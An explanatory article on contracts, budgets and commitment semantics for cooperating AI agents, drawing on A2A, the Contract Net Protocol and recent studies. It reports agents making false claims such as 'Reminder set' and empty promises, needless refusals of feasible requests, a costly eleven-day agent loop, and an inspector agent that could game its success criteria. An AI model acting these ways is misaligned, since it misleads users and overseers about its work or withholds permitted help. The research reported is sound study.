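# Contracts between cooperating AI agents as a basis for trust and accountability

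## What a contract between AI agents is

A contract between AI agents states explicitly what one or more agents must do, under what conditions, and what happens if they do not. Software agents that belong to different people and firms have begun to hand each other tasks, trade goods and share work, and some researchers and companies think contracts could make these dealings safer. Their proposals come from law, economics and software engineering, where the word "contract" has somewhat different meanings. The proposals are all broadly meant to let agents do business when their owners have no particular reason to trust each other, and to make someone accountable when something goes wrong.

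### Agents and their principals

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. Most of today's agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and use tools to search the web, send messages, place orders or make payments. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The difference between agents and other AI systems is one of degree. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the boundary is not always clear.

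A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact and adjust their behavior to one another. A single company might run the whole system, splitting a large job among a dozen of its own agents. Contracts matter more when the agents have different principals, because then even perfectly obedient agents can conflict, as when one firm wants a low price and the other a high one. Researchers call an AI system aligned when it acts on its principal's values and preferences, and Hammond and colleagues stress that such alignment does not prevent conflict between principals whose interests diverge.

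Until recently, a firm that wanted its agent to work with another firm's agent had to write custom code for each pair. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to remove that step. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that an agent using the protocol publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and delegates a task without a human arranging the handover. After one year, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), and firms already use it in supply chains, among other places. The commercial reason for adopting it is flexibility. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that common protocols let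 a business mix agents from several providers and choose among them on cost or performance.

Some agents already make deals. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that negotiate with suppliers while companies work out how much authority to give them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) recounts an experiment from December 2025 in which the AI developer gave 69 of its employees an agent each and let the agents trade the employees' belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human signed off on any of them. In parallel runs, which did not lead to real exchanges, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the stronger model represented the seller and $38 when the weaker one did. People with weaker agents mostly did not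 notice that they were doing worse. The experiment is good evidence that agents can negotiate but poor evidence about whether strangers' agents honor their agreements, since the parties were colleagues who then met in the office to swap the goods.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact faster than people can oversee them. They conclude that safeguards have to be in place before the agents start. Contracts could be one such safeguard.

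### The parts of a contract

Suppose a buyer's agent orders 500 pump parts from a seller's agent for $10,000, to be delivered within five days. A reasonably complete contract for this order would have six parts.

| Part | What it settles | In the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Who takes on the obligations, and for whom each agent acts | The buying firm and the selling firm, through their agents |
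| Commitments | What each party owes the other | 500 parts within five days; $10,000 |
| Preconditions | What must be true before an obligation applies | The buyer owes the money only once the parts have arrived |
| Monitoring | How anyone can tell whether the parties kept to the terms | The courier's record and a count on arrival |
| Remedy | What follows a breach | A refund, or $500 off for each day of delay |
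| Liability | Who must compensate for harm | The seller, if a faulty part floods a customer's plant |

A commitment here is an obligation that one party (the debtor) owes another (the creditor) once a stated condition holds. The seller is the debtor for the parts, and the buyer is the debtor for the money. A breach is a failure to do what the contract requires. Enforcement is whatever prevents a breach, penalizes it or allows it to be undone, such as a blocked message, an automatic payment or a court order. Many contracts for software also contain an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the contract runs, such as that the buyer's agent never shares the firm's bank details.

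A contract between AI agents can take many forms. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, list a few scribbles on a napkin, pages of legal prose, and code that computes who owes what. They add that a record has a practical use, because an outside authority cannot enforce an agreement unless it can find out what the agents agreed to.

### Three meanings of the word

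Programmers use "contract" to mean a specification that a computer checks software against. For example, a firm might write a rule that its purchasing agent may never commit more than $10,000 to one order, and run a monitor that blocks any message that breaks the rule. This kind of contract restricts the firm's own agent and doesn't require a second party's agreement.

To economists and game theorists, a contract is an agreement that changes the parties' incentives. For example, a seller's agent could put down a $2,000 deposit that goes automatically to the buyer if the parts arrive late. Economists call this kind of conditional transfer a side payment. The agent can still deliver late, but it would lose the deposit.

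In law, a contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and the parties to the pump order are the two firms, regardless of what their software exchanged. It is unclear how well the law handles deals that agents make themselves. Hammond and colleagues call the status of agents' contractual obligations underdeveloped, and Anthropic wrote after its office experiment that the legal frameworks do not exist yet.

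A deal can be a contract in all of these senses or only some. The seller may have signed a legally binding order while nothing in its software stops its agent from promising the same 500 parts to someone else. An automatic deposit can work between two anonymous agents even if no court could find their owners. So evidence that one kind of contract works is only weak evidence that the others do.

### What can go wrong with 500 pump parts

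By day six, no parts have arrived. The seller's agent may have accepted the order although the warehouse held only 300. It may have made an error, such as reading 500 as 50 or relying on a stock figure it had invented, as language models sometimes do. It may have acted opportunistically and sold the parts to another customer who offered $13,000 on day two. Or the two agents may have misunderstood each other, with the buyer's agent meaning arrival within five days and the seller's agent meaning dispatch within five working days. Whatever the cause, the buyer may find no one to sue, because the seller's agent has disappeared and nothing in the messages identifies a firm behind it.

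These failures need different solutions. A penalty discourages opportunism, but it cannot supply 200 missing parts; a stock check before acceptance would have caught the shortage. Precise wording prevents misunderstanding, but it does not stop a seller that understands the contract from shipping the parts elsewhere. Any remedy is of little use if the buyer cannot find the party that owes it.

### Why a bare promise is weak

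Theorists have studied opportunism more than any other failure, usually through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In this example, the two agents deal only once and act at the same moment, with no refunds or courts. The seller's agent can send good parts or scrap, and the buyer's agent can send a real payment or one that will bounce. The numbers below show how much each side values each outcome, with the buyer's number first.

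| | Seller sends good parts | Seller sends scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer's payment bounces | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the seller sends good parts, the buyer gets 2 by paying and 3 by cheating. If the seller sends scrap, the buyer gets 0 by paying and 1 by cheating. Cheating is better by 1 in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that leaves a player better off than any alternative, whatever the others do. The seller's payoffs have the same structure, so two self-interested agents both cheat and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both were honest.

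That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If one agent switched to honesty while the other kept cheating, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by cheating.

If both agents promise beforehand to be honest, the payoffs in the table don't change, and cheating still gives each agent more. Game theorists call such promises "cheap talk". A penalty for cheating changes the payoffs. If the penalty were 1.5, the buyer would get 2 for paying and 1.5 for cheating when the seller is honest, and 0 for paying and −0.5 for cheating when the seller cheats. Any penalty above 1 makes honesty the dominant strategy, provided that somebody reliably detects the cheating and collects the penalty.

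A promise is still not enough if the two agents act in turn. If the buyer pays first, the seller gets 2 for sending good parts and 3 for sending scrap, so a buyer that expects scrap will not order. Human traders deal with this problem through repeat business and reputation. Wyse and colleagues doubt that agents can rely on these to the same degree, because anyone can start an agent and shut it down at will, and a cheat can return under another name. Reputation works better for an agent that visibly acts for a well-known firm, because cheating could damage the firm's reputation.

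In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on the game in the table, with the same payoffs, and on three other games in which private gain conflicts with the common good. With nothing to support cooperation, the recent models almost always defected (cheated), usually in every round. Only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers had told each model to maximise its own points, so the result shows how models act when they pursue one side's interest, not that they are selfish by nature. Pursuing one side's interest is roughly what a firm wants from its purchasing agent.

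An agent therefore needs a way to make its commitments credible. A commitment is credible when the other side believes the agent will carry it out, and the best reason to believe this is that the agent cannot back out or would face a heavy penalty if it did.

### Trust and accountability

A contract can provide trust or accountability without the other, although people often expect both. Trust is a reason to rely on an agent beforehand. Accountability means that someone identifiable must explain the outcome afterwards and bear its consequences. If a third party holds a buyer's $10,000 until the parts arrive, the buyer has a reason to deal with a seller it cannot identify, but nobody to hold accountable if the parts later crack. If the seller is instead a registered company with a very poor delivery record, the buyer knows whom to hold accountable but has little reason to rely on the company.

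Accountability is harder to assign when more agents are involved. Say the seller's agent hands the packing to a warehouse agent, which books a courier's agent, and the parts arrive broken. Each of the three may have done something defensible given what the others told it. Hammond and colleagues compare this with the diffusion of responsibility in human groups, where everyone assumes that someone else will act. Missing records make accountability harder still. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, describes an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built from several agents. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. Schifter would still choose the protocol again, but this system operated within one company. Such gaps are likely to matter more between firms that may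 end up in a dispute.

### The dangers contracts are meant to reduce

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but still get in each other's way. In one of their experiments, one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 learned to pull right for an ambulance, as in America, and another learned to pull left, as in India. Together they blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulated runs, while untrained copies did so in 2 of 40. The models were weak by present standards, but the conflicting rules caused the failure, and more capable models could have the same conflict. An agreement on which side to use would have prevented the problem, if the agents had had time to make one.

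Conflict, in the broad sense used here, is any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. One example is when both sides cheat over the pump parts. Collusion is cooperation that harms outsiders, such as price-fixing between sellers, and a binding contract can make it worse.

The survey also names seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

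- information asymmetries, where one agent knows something that another does not;
- network effects, where a small change in one agent or connection spreads through the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours badly behaved agents;
- destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback between trading programs in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes;
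- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency, where a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has;
- multi-agent security, meaning attacks that exploit the number and variety of agents.

Contracts most directly address problems of commitment and trust. They can also help with hidden information by requiring a party to disclose its stock or submit to inspection. They might help with runaway dynamics by capping what an agent may spend or trade. A contract between two agents seems less likely to help with selection pressures or emergent agency, which arise from the population as a whole.

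Binding commitments also have drawbacks. Hammond and colleagues describe the power to bind oneself as dual-use. It can make threats credible as well as offers, and an extortionist who can credibly promise to restore a victim's files after payment can make more money than one who cannot. Binding terms are also rigid. A contract that releases $10,000 when a courier scans the parcel will release it even if the box is empty, and if the designers left no way to stop the payment, the buyer's only recourse is to try to recover the money from the seller.

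## The Contract Net Protocol and contracts that cap budgets

Computer scientists were writing contracts for software agents decades before language models existed. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how a network of small computers can share out the parts of a large problem without a central machine directing them. Smith modelled the process on how a firm puts a job out to tender. A machine with a task to assign acts as the manager, machines that could do the task bid for it, and the manager picks one as the contractor. Any machine can play either role, and a contractor that splits up its job becomes the manager of the pieces.

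### From announcement to report

Smith's main example was a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic across a large area. Some machines had plenty of computing power but no sensors, so they relied on others for data. Such a machine, called the manager, started by broadcasting a task announcement with a short description of the task, the eligibility conditions (a bidder had to have a sensor and be in the manager's area), the information a bid should include, and a deadline. Machines that didn't meet the conditions didn't reply, which reduced network traffic.

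An eligible machine ranks the announcements and, once it is idle, bids on the top one. In the traffic network, the sensor machines ranked the nearest manager's announcements highest to avoid communication problems, and their bids listed their position and sensors. The manager looked for a set of bidders that would cover its area with a good mix of sensors, and sent each winner an award naming the sensors to use. A contractor can send interim reports before delivering its results in a final report. The manager can send a termination message, which cancels the contract and any subcontracts under it.

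The same sequence works for language-model agents. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a bid states how long the agent expects to take, how confident it is and what resources it needs. Suppose a pump maker's agent wants 600 photographs of parts checked for cracks. It announces the task to four agents and requires an image model, which one of them lacks. The other three bid:

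| Bidder | Time | Share of cracks it expects to find | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 95% | 900,000 |
| B | 12 minutes | 92% | 600,000 |
| C | 5 minutes | 70% | 200,000 |

(A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one; model providers charge by the token.) Smith left the rule for ranking bids to whoever designs the system. If this manager wants the fastest result that finds at least 90% of the cracks, B wins. The manager sends B the photographs with the award. B reports after 300 of them and lists the cracked parts in its final report.

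### What Smith's contract left out

The contract settles who does which task and who reports to whom. This makes the network robust, because if the agent doing a task breaks down, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again. The resulting division of labor is not always the best one, because each manager chooses without knowing what the others need. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) gives an example with two managers and two bidders. The first manager rates bidder X at 0.9 and bidder Y at 0.8, and the second rates them at 0.8 and 0.2. If the first manager takes X, the second must take Y, and the ratings add up to 1.1. Swapping the bidders would give 1.6. In the few experiments Davis and Smith had run, such mismatches did not seriously hurt performance.

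Smith's contract also has no penalties. A machine that bids cannot refuse the award, but it owes nothing if it delivers late or not at all. The manager can cancel a half-finished job without paying for the work. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, point out that this was acceptable only because the machines were not self-interested and did not need to be compensated for lost work. For self-interested agents, they propose letting either side leave a contract by paying a penalty fixed in advance. For example, a contractor that has agreed to work for $100, with a penalty of $30, can leave for a $150 offer and have $120 after paying the penalty. An agent may delay leaving in the hope that the other side will leave first and pay. Sandholm and Lesser prove that both sides can still expect to do better than under a contract neither can leave.

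Later standards did not fill this gap. The *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (2002), from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), added messages for rejecting a bid and reporting that a task had failed. It made an accepted proposal a commitment to do the work, but explicitly left the effects of cancelling for others to define.

Smith and Davis could ignore dishonesty too, since they were designing machines "willing to accommodate one another". In a market, bidder C could falsely claim that it will find 93% of the cracks. It would then meet the manager's threshold and win as the fastest bidder. An honest bidder could also make an inaccurate claim. *COALESCE* (2025) notes that a language model's skills are often qualitative and its results vary from run to run, which makes it hard to compare bids or to tell whether a contractor has fulfilled its contract.

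Auction rules can remove an agent's incentive to lie about its costs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes adding sealed bids to A2A, the protocol for communication between agents. Each bidder attaches a digital fingerprint of its bid, so it cannot change the bid after seeing the others. The design follows a family of auctions in which, for a single task, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If three agents bid their true costs of $4, $6 and $9, the first wins and receives $6. Bidding $5 would still earn it $6, and bidding $7 would lose it the job, so it has no reason to misstate its costs, though it could still exaggerate how many cracks it will find.

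### A contract with a budget

The Contract Net doesn't limit the resources a contractor may use. That mattered little when one laboratory owned all the machines, but agents built on language models cost money at every step. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with a reported incident from late 2025, in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. Smith's contracts settle which agent does a task, and the paper extends them to limit the resources that agent may use. Its contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

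| Part | What it specifies | For the crack inspection |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives | 600 photographs |
| O, output | The form and minimum quality of the result | A list of cracked parts |
| S, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | An image model, but no payment tools |
| R, resources | A budget for each resource | 600,000 tokens and 50 calls to outside services |
| T, time | How long the contract runs | 15 minutes |
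| Φ, success criteria | What counts as fulfilling it | Every photograph checked; 90% of cracks found in a test sample |
| Ψ, termination conditions | What ends it regardless of success | Budget or time used up, cancellation, a fatal error |

Each success criterion has a weight, and the agent fulfills the contract once the weights of the criteria it has met add up to a set threshold. Suppose checking every photograph has a weight of 0.6 and passing the accuracy test has a weight of 0.4. The agent must do both if the threshold is 1, but if the threshold is 0.6, it can fulfill the contract just by checking every photograph, even if it misses most of the cracks.

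A contract begins as a draft and becomes active once the necessary resources are available. It then ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated (the agent broke a limit), expired (time ran out) or terminated (someone cancelled it). Each ending is recorded, so an auditor can see which contracts went wrong and how.

The software shows the agent how much of its budget remains. The agent may ignore this, but a separate monitor adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent once it exceeds a limit. Ye's accompanying software package, also called *Agent Contracts*, can limit individual tools as well, for example to five web searches and three code executions within a total of 20 tool uses.

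### Dividing a budget among agents

When an agent delegates part of its work, it drafts a subcontract for each worker. Ye and Tan's conservation rule requires that the workers' combined budgets never exceed the parent contract's budget. A worker that delegates further must draw its helpers' budgets from its own, so adding layers of delegation cannot increase the total.

Suppose a coordinator has 100,000 tokens and three workers: a researcher, an analyst and a writer. It holds back 10,000 as a reserve, in line with Ye and Tan's suggestion of 10–15%. It expects the tasks to need effort in the ratio 4:3:2, so it gives the workers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000. The researcher finishes after using 28,000, and its unused 12,000 go into a common pool with the reserve, making 22,000. If the analyst needs 38,000, the coordinator can give it another 8,000 from the pool. If the writer then uses its full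 20,000, the whole job takes 86,000 tokens.

A contract cannot strictly enforce its token budget, because the software can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only after the call ends. Ye and Tan acknowledge that they cannot stop a call midway, so a single large call can exceed the budget, and the monitor can only block the next one. Capping the length of each answer reduces the overrun, but real-time enforcement would require changes by the model providers.

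This happened in one of their trials, where a worker with a cap of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. If the researcher in the example did the same and the other two spent their full budgets, the total would be 106,000, even though the coordinator had allocated only 90,000. To stay within 100,000, the coordinator would have to cut the other workers' budgets. The software can therefore guarantee the sum of the budgets but not the sum spent, which depends on the size of the last call.

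### What the experiments compared

Ye and Tan ran four experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, small Google models from 2025. The largest savings came from a pair of agents solving 70 programming problems. One agent wrote code, and the other tested it and either approved it or sent it back. The pair worked on each problem twice, once with a contract and once without. With the contract, they had a budget of 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on what remained. Without it, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no updates.

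Average use fell 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. Variance is measured in squared units, so the standard deviation fell by a smaller factor of 23, from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200, which is still a large gain in predictability. The share of problems solved also fell, from 60.0% (42 of 70) to 52.9% (37 of 70). The difference was not statistically significant, but a test with 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size. Even with the lower success rate, the number of tokens used per solved problem fell to about a ninth.

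The token budget itself probably caused none of the savings. Runs averaged 3,461 tokens, with so small a spread that none can have come near 50,000. The savings must have come from the limit on rounds, the budget updates or both. The experiment cannot separate their effects, because the runs without a contract lacked both. The number of model calls only halved, so the average call must also have become much shorter. The agents may have written less because they knew about the budget, or they may have had shorter histories to reread.

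An experiment tested the conservation rule on three agents, a researcher, an analyst and a writer, who worked on 50 topics, once with budgets and once without. In all 50 contracted trials, the workers' budgets stayed within the parent's. The software enforces the rule when it hands out the budgets, so this result shows that the software does the arithmetic correctly but shows little about the agents. Other language models graded the reports, and the grades varied far less under contract (a standard deviation of 1.75 against 9.07). Much of that gap comes from one very bad report written without a contract. When that report is excluded, the variance without contracts is only 1.4 times the variance with them, and the probability that the difference is real is 88.5%.

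The rise in success from 70% to 86% comes from a comparison between two kinds of contract, with no uncontracted runs at all. The agents solved 50 logic puzzles in each of three modes:

| Mode | Reasoning allowed | Time limit | Solved | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | None beyond the answer | 30 seconds | 70% | 26% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 76% | 14% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 86% | 10% |

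Balanced mode solved eight more puzzles than urgent mode and timed out on eight fewer, so the longer time limit may explain much of the improvement, apart from the extra reasoning. Either way, agents with more time and computing power solved more puzzles, which is useful for setting budgets but doesn't show that having a contract helps.

The last experiment used 24 scenarios in which an agent had to write urgent messages in a crisis. Agents whose contract set a quality threshold and a limit on revisions used 23% fewer tokens than agents without a contract, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own draft and never submitted anything.

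### What a spending cap secures

A budget or a simple limit on rounds would almost certainly have stopped the $47,000 loop within hours. Ye and Tan found that all eight of the major agent frameworks they surveyed already offer such limits. Their contract adds a common format that ties the limits to a task and passes them on when the task is delegated. When a job overspends, the records show which worker exceeded its budget and which coordinator set that budget.

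Ye and Tan hold the coordinator accountable for the budgets it chooses, because the workers usually exist for a single task and cannot be punished afterwards. But the coordinator is software too, and none of the contract's seven parts identifies the person or firm behind it. The contract also provides no compensation for a customer who receives a bad result. It is a contract in the programmer's sense, a set of limits that an owner imposes on its own agents. The monitor must be able to count a worker's tokens and halt the worker, and a buyer normally cannot do either to an agent running on a supplier's computers.

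Within one firm, too, staying within budget is not evidence of good work. The agent inspecting parts for cracks could label every part sound without opening a photograph and finish early and far under budget. Only the success criteria could be used to detect this, and only if someone has photographs with known cracks to test the agent on.

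## Social commitments and promises agents cannot keep

A token budget limits what an agent may use, but a buyer cares more about what the seller's agent has promised. Knowing that requires a rule for what counts as a promise. Computer scientists argued over this rule in the 1990s, when they designed the first common languages for software agents. Many came to treat a promise as a public commitment, and researchers have recently used that idea to test whether language models promise things they cannot do.

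### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

In the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which dates from the early 1990s, each message names the act its sender is performing, such as "tell" or "ask-if". *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) lists KQML among the best-known agent protocols from before language models. Another is FIPA-ACL, from FIPA, the body that also standardised the Contract Net's messages. FIPA-ACL has 22 kinds of act, which FIPA made a formal standard in December 2002 (FIPA, 2002).

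The agent communication languages FIPA-ACL and KQML both define an act by what the sender believes and intends. In FIPA-ACL, an agent may "inform" another of something only if it believes the statement and does not think the other agent already knows whether it is true. *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) gave KQML similar rules, under which an agent may ask a question only if it knows that the other agent will process it. FIPA-ACL treats agreeing to a request as informing the other agent of an intention to carry it out.

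Suppose the seller's agent agrees to deliver 500 pump parts and then delivers nothing. By these definitions, it used the language correctly if it intended to deliver when it sent the message. The buyer has no way to check that intention. The rules also work poorly for bargaining. The seller's agent could not "inform" the buyer's agent of the agreed price of $10,000 to close the deal, because the buyer's agent already knows the price.

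Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, objected in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (2000) that no outsider can check such definitions. Nobody can verify an agent's beliefs without access to its internal construction, and even full access does not settle what it believes. Agents in an open market come from different builders and serve different owners, so outsiders normally have no such access. This is still true of agents built on language models. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* that A2A lets agents work together without exposing their internal logic. Liu (2026) attributes the decline of the first agent languages in *The Civilization Framework* to their unverifiable definitions, heavy technical requirements and poor fit with the web.

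### Commitments on the public record

Singh proposed defining messages by the obligations they create. Auctions already work this way, because raising a hand counts as a bid whatever the person meant by it. Likewise, an agent that sends a promise is obliged to do what it promised, and anyone who saw the message can record the obligation.

Researchers write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, action). Singh (1999), in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, specifies that conditions normally concern the world and not any agent's mind. If a seller's agent believes it has shipped the parts but they are still in the warehouse, it has not kept its commitment.

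The pump order contains two commitments:

- C(seller, buyer, the buyer orders, 500 parts arrive within five days)
- C(buyer, seller, 500 parts have arrived, the buyer pays $10,000 within two days)

Singh's university course *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019) lists seven operations on a commitment. Creating a commitment establishes it. The commitment detaches when its condition comes true, so that the debtor owes the action unconditionally, and the debtor discharges it by performing the action. The debtor can cancel the commitment, and the creditor can release the debtor from it. Delegating the commitment replaces the debtor, and assigning it replaces the creditor.

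The first four rows of this table show how the order proceeds when all goes well. Each other row shows a different way it could proceed after the buyer has ordered.

| Event | Operation | Who owes what afterwards | In breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent offers the parts | Create the delivery commitment | The seller owes 500 parts if the buyer orders | Nobody |
| The buyer's agent orders and promises to pay | Detach delivery; create the payment commitment | The seller owes 500 parts by day five; the buyer owes $10,000 if they arrive | Nobody |
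| The parts arrive on day four | Discharge delivery; detach payment | The buyer owes $10,000 by day six | Nobody |
| The buyer pays | Discharge payment | Nobody owes anything | Nobody |
| On day two, the seller's agent backs out to take a $13,000 offer | Cancel delivery | The seller owes whatever remedy the contract sets | The seller |
| The buyer no longer needs the parts and lets the seller off | Release the seller from delivery | Nobody owes anything | Nobody |
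| The seller passes the order to a wholesaler, which accepts it | Delegate delivery | The wholesaler owes 500 parts by day five, and the seller stays responsible | Nobody yet |
| The seller sells its claim to a bank | Assign payment | The buyer owes the bank $10,000 if the parts arrive | Nobody |

The seller's agent can cancel its offer without breach until the buyer orders, but cancelling after that is a breach. If day five passes without a delivery, the seller is in breach even though it has cancelled nothing, and the buyer owes nothing because the condition for payment was never met. The same applies if only 300 parts arrive, which leaves the buyer with 300 parts and no obligation to pay for them. The agents could avoid this problem by adding a commitment that the buyer will pay $20 for each part in an incomplete delivery.

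A remedy can itself be a commitment, such as one to pay $500 for each day of delay if the parts have not arrived by day five. In Singh's version of delegation, the original debtor remains ultimately responsible, so if the seller delegates its commitment to a wholesaler that then disappears, the buyer can still hold the seller responsible.

An observer can work out who is in breach from the messages and the delivery record, without knowing anything about how either agent works. But somebody has to keep that record, and Liu points out that research on commitments never settled who should. A record alone also doesn't enforce the commitments.

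In Singh's account, an agent that makes a promise also claims that the promised thing will happen, that the agent intends to do it, and that the agent is able to do it. Intentions are private and nobody can be sure of the future, but a person or program can often check the agent's ability when it makes the promise.

### Promises with nothing behind them

A chatbot without tools that replies "I'll remind you tomorrow" cannot keep that promise, because it runs only when the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing back control. Whether the agent can keep the promise depends on how its operator has set it up, so a checker can spot an empty promise as soon as the agent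 makes it.

A promise can be empty for three reasons:

- In a capability failure, the agent has no means of performing the action, as when it promises to email a summary but has no email tool.
- In a temporal failure, the action falls due when the agent is not running and nothing will start it.
- In an agentive failure, somebody else has to act and the agent has no way to delegate the task, as in "A colleague will call you back".

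An agent that has the right tool to keep a promise must still use it. Tang and colleagues call a promise anchored if the agent calls an enabling tool in the same turn, for example by creating the reminder it promised. They count both unanchored promises and false claims, such as "Reminder set" when no reminder exists, as failures. Their test for anchoring checks only whether the agent called a suitable tool, so a reminder for the wrong day would pass.

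The experiment used 293 requests that invite a promise about the future. Of these, 93 asked for reminders or follow-ups, and 50 each asked the agent to watch for an event, arrange a callback, deliver something later or remember a fact for the next conversation. The models faced every request in five setups:

| Setup | Tools |
|---|---|
| No tools | None |
| Basic | Clock, calculator and document search |
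| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus scheduled tasks and reminders |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus a way to pass cases to a human team |

Each setup came with and without a short statement of the agent's runtime (when it runs and what lasts after the turn). The model also played two roles, a general assistant and a support agent for a utility company. Four small open-weight models, the 8–14 billion parameter versions of Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3, produced 23,440 responses in total. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, answered the same requests in a separate run.

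When the small models acted as general assistants, with no tools and no description of the runtime, they failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty promise in 37.2% and a false claim in 8.7%. Their failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 to 59.7% for Ministral 3. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses, and in 81.6% it openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves.

Tools helped the small models, but each tool mostly removed the failures it was suited to. The failure rate was 32.8% with basic tools, 28.8% with memory, 23.7% with tickets and 14.8% with a scheduler. Models with a scheduler almost never made impossible promises about timing, but they still promised to send emails. With no tools, agentive failures made up 27.3% of the support agent's promises, against 1.3% of the general assistant's. An agent that speaks for a company seems more inclined to promise other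 people's work, which is a concern for any firm whose agent takes orders.

With a scheduler, the small models left unanchored 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call, compared with 1.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Tang and colleagues conclude that even the frontier model sometimes fails to use a tool it has. The evidence for this is thin, since the uncertainty range for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 0% to 4% and the estimate probably rests on very few promises.

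### Three fixes and their cost in refusals

An agent could avoid every empty promise by refusing every request, so Tang and colleagues also measured needless refusals, the share of feasible requests that the agent declined. They tested three fixes on the small models. The first, which uses the fewest resources, is a description of the runtime that contains facts such as "You run only when the user sends a message" but no instructions. The second is a "capability card", which contains instructions to call the right tool now or say plainly that the model cannot help. The third is a checker that inspects each finished reply and has the same model rewrite any that fail.

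| | Failures, no tools | Failures, scheduler | Needless refusals, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Statement of the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

The statement nearly halved failures when the agent had no tools but had no effect when it had a scheduler. Knowing that it would not run tomorrow did not make a model more likely to set the reminder today. The capability card prevented most failures without tools, but with a scheduler it more than doubled needless refusals, in which models declined to set reminders they could have set.

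Checking and rewriting did best overall, although its needless refusals rose by 5 percentage points when the agent had memory instead of a scheduler. The results probably overstate how well it works somewhat, because the checker that flagged the replies also graded the rewritten ones and could miss the same failures again. Rewriting also never sets the reminder, so the user gets an honest answer instead of a false one but still has to arrange the reminder some other way.

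The 45.9% figure depends on the requests and on the judge. The researchers wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates, and across both roles these produced failures in 51.7% of responses, compared with 26.2% for requests adapted from voice-assistant commands and 12.0% for those adapted from customer support. The judge also over-reported failures. Two people labelled a sample of the small models' responses and agreed with only 69% of the failures the judge reported. After correcting for this, Tang and colleagues estimate a rate of at least 31.5%.

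The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain because the model was also the judge and so graded its own replies. The human labellers checked only the small models' replies. The difference between 4.4% and 45.9% is probably too large to be mostly due to lenient grading, but GPT-6.1 Sol's true rate could well be higher.

The creditor in every test was a human user, and each conversation lasted one turn. Nobody measured what happens when another agent relies on the promise. A buyer's agent might question a vague assurance that a person would accept, or pass it on to the factory as fact.

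### Breaking and misreporting feasible promises

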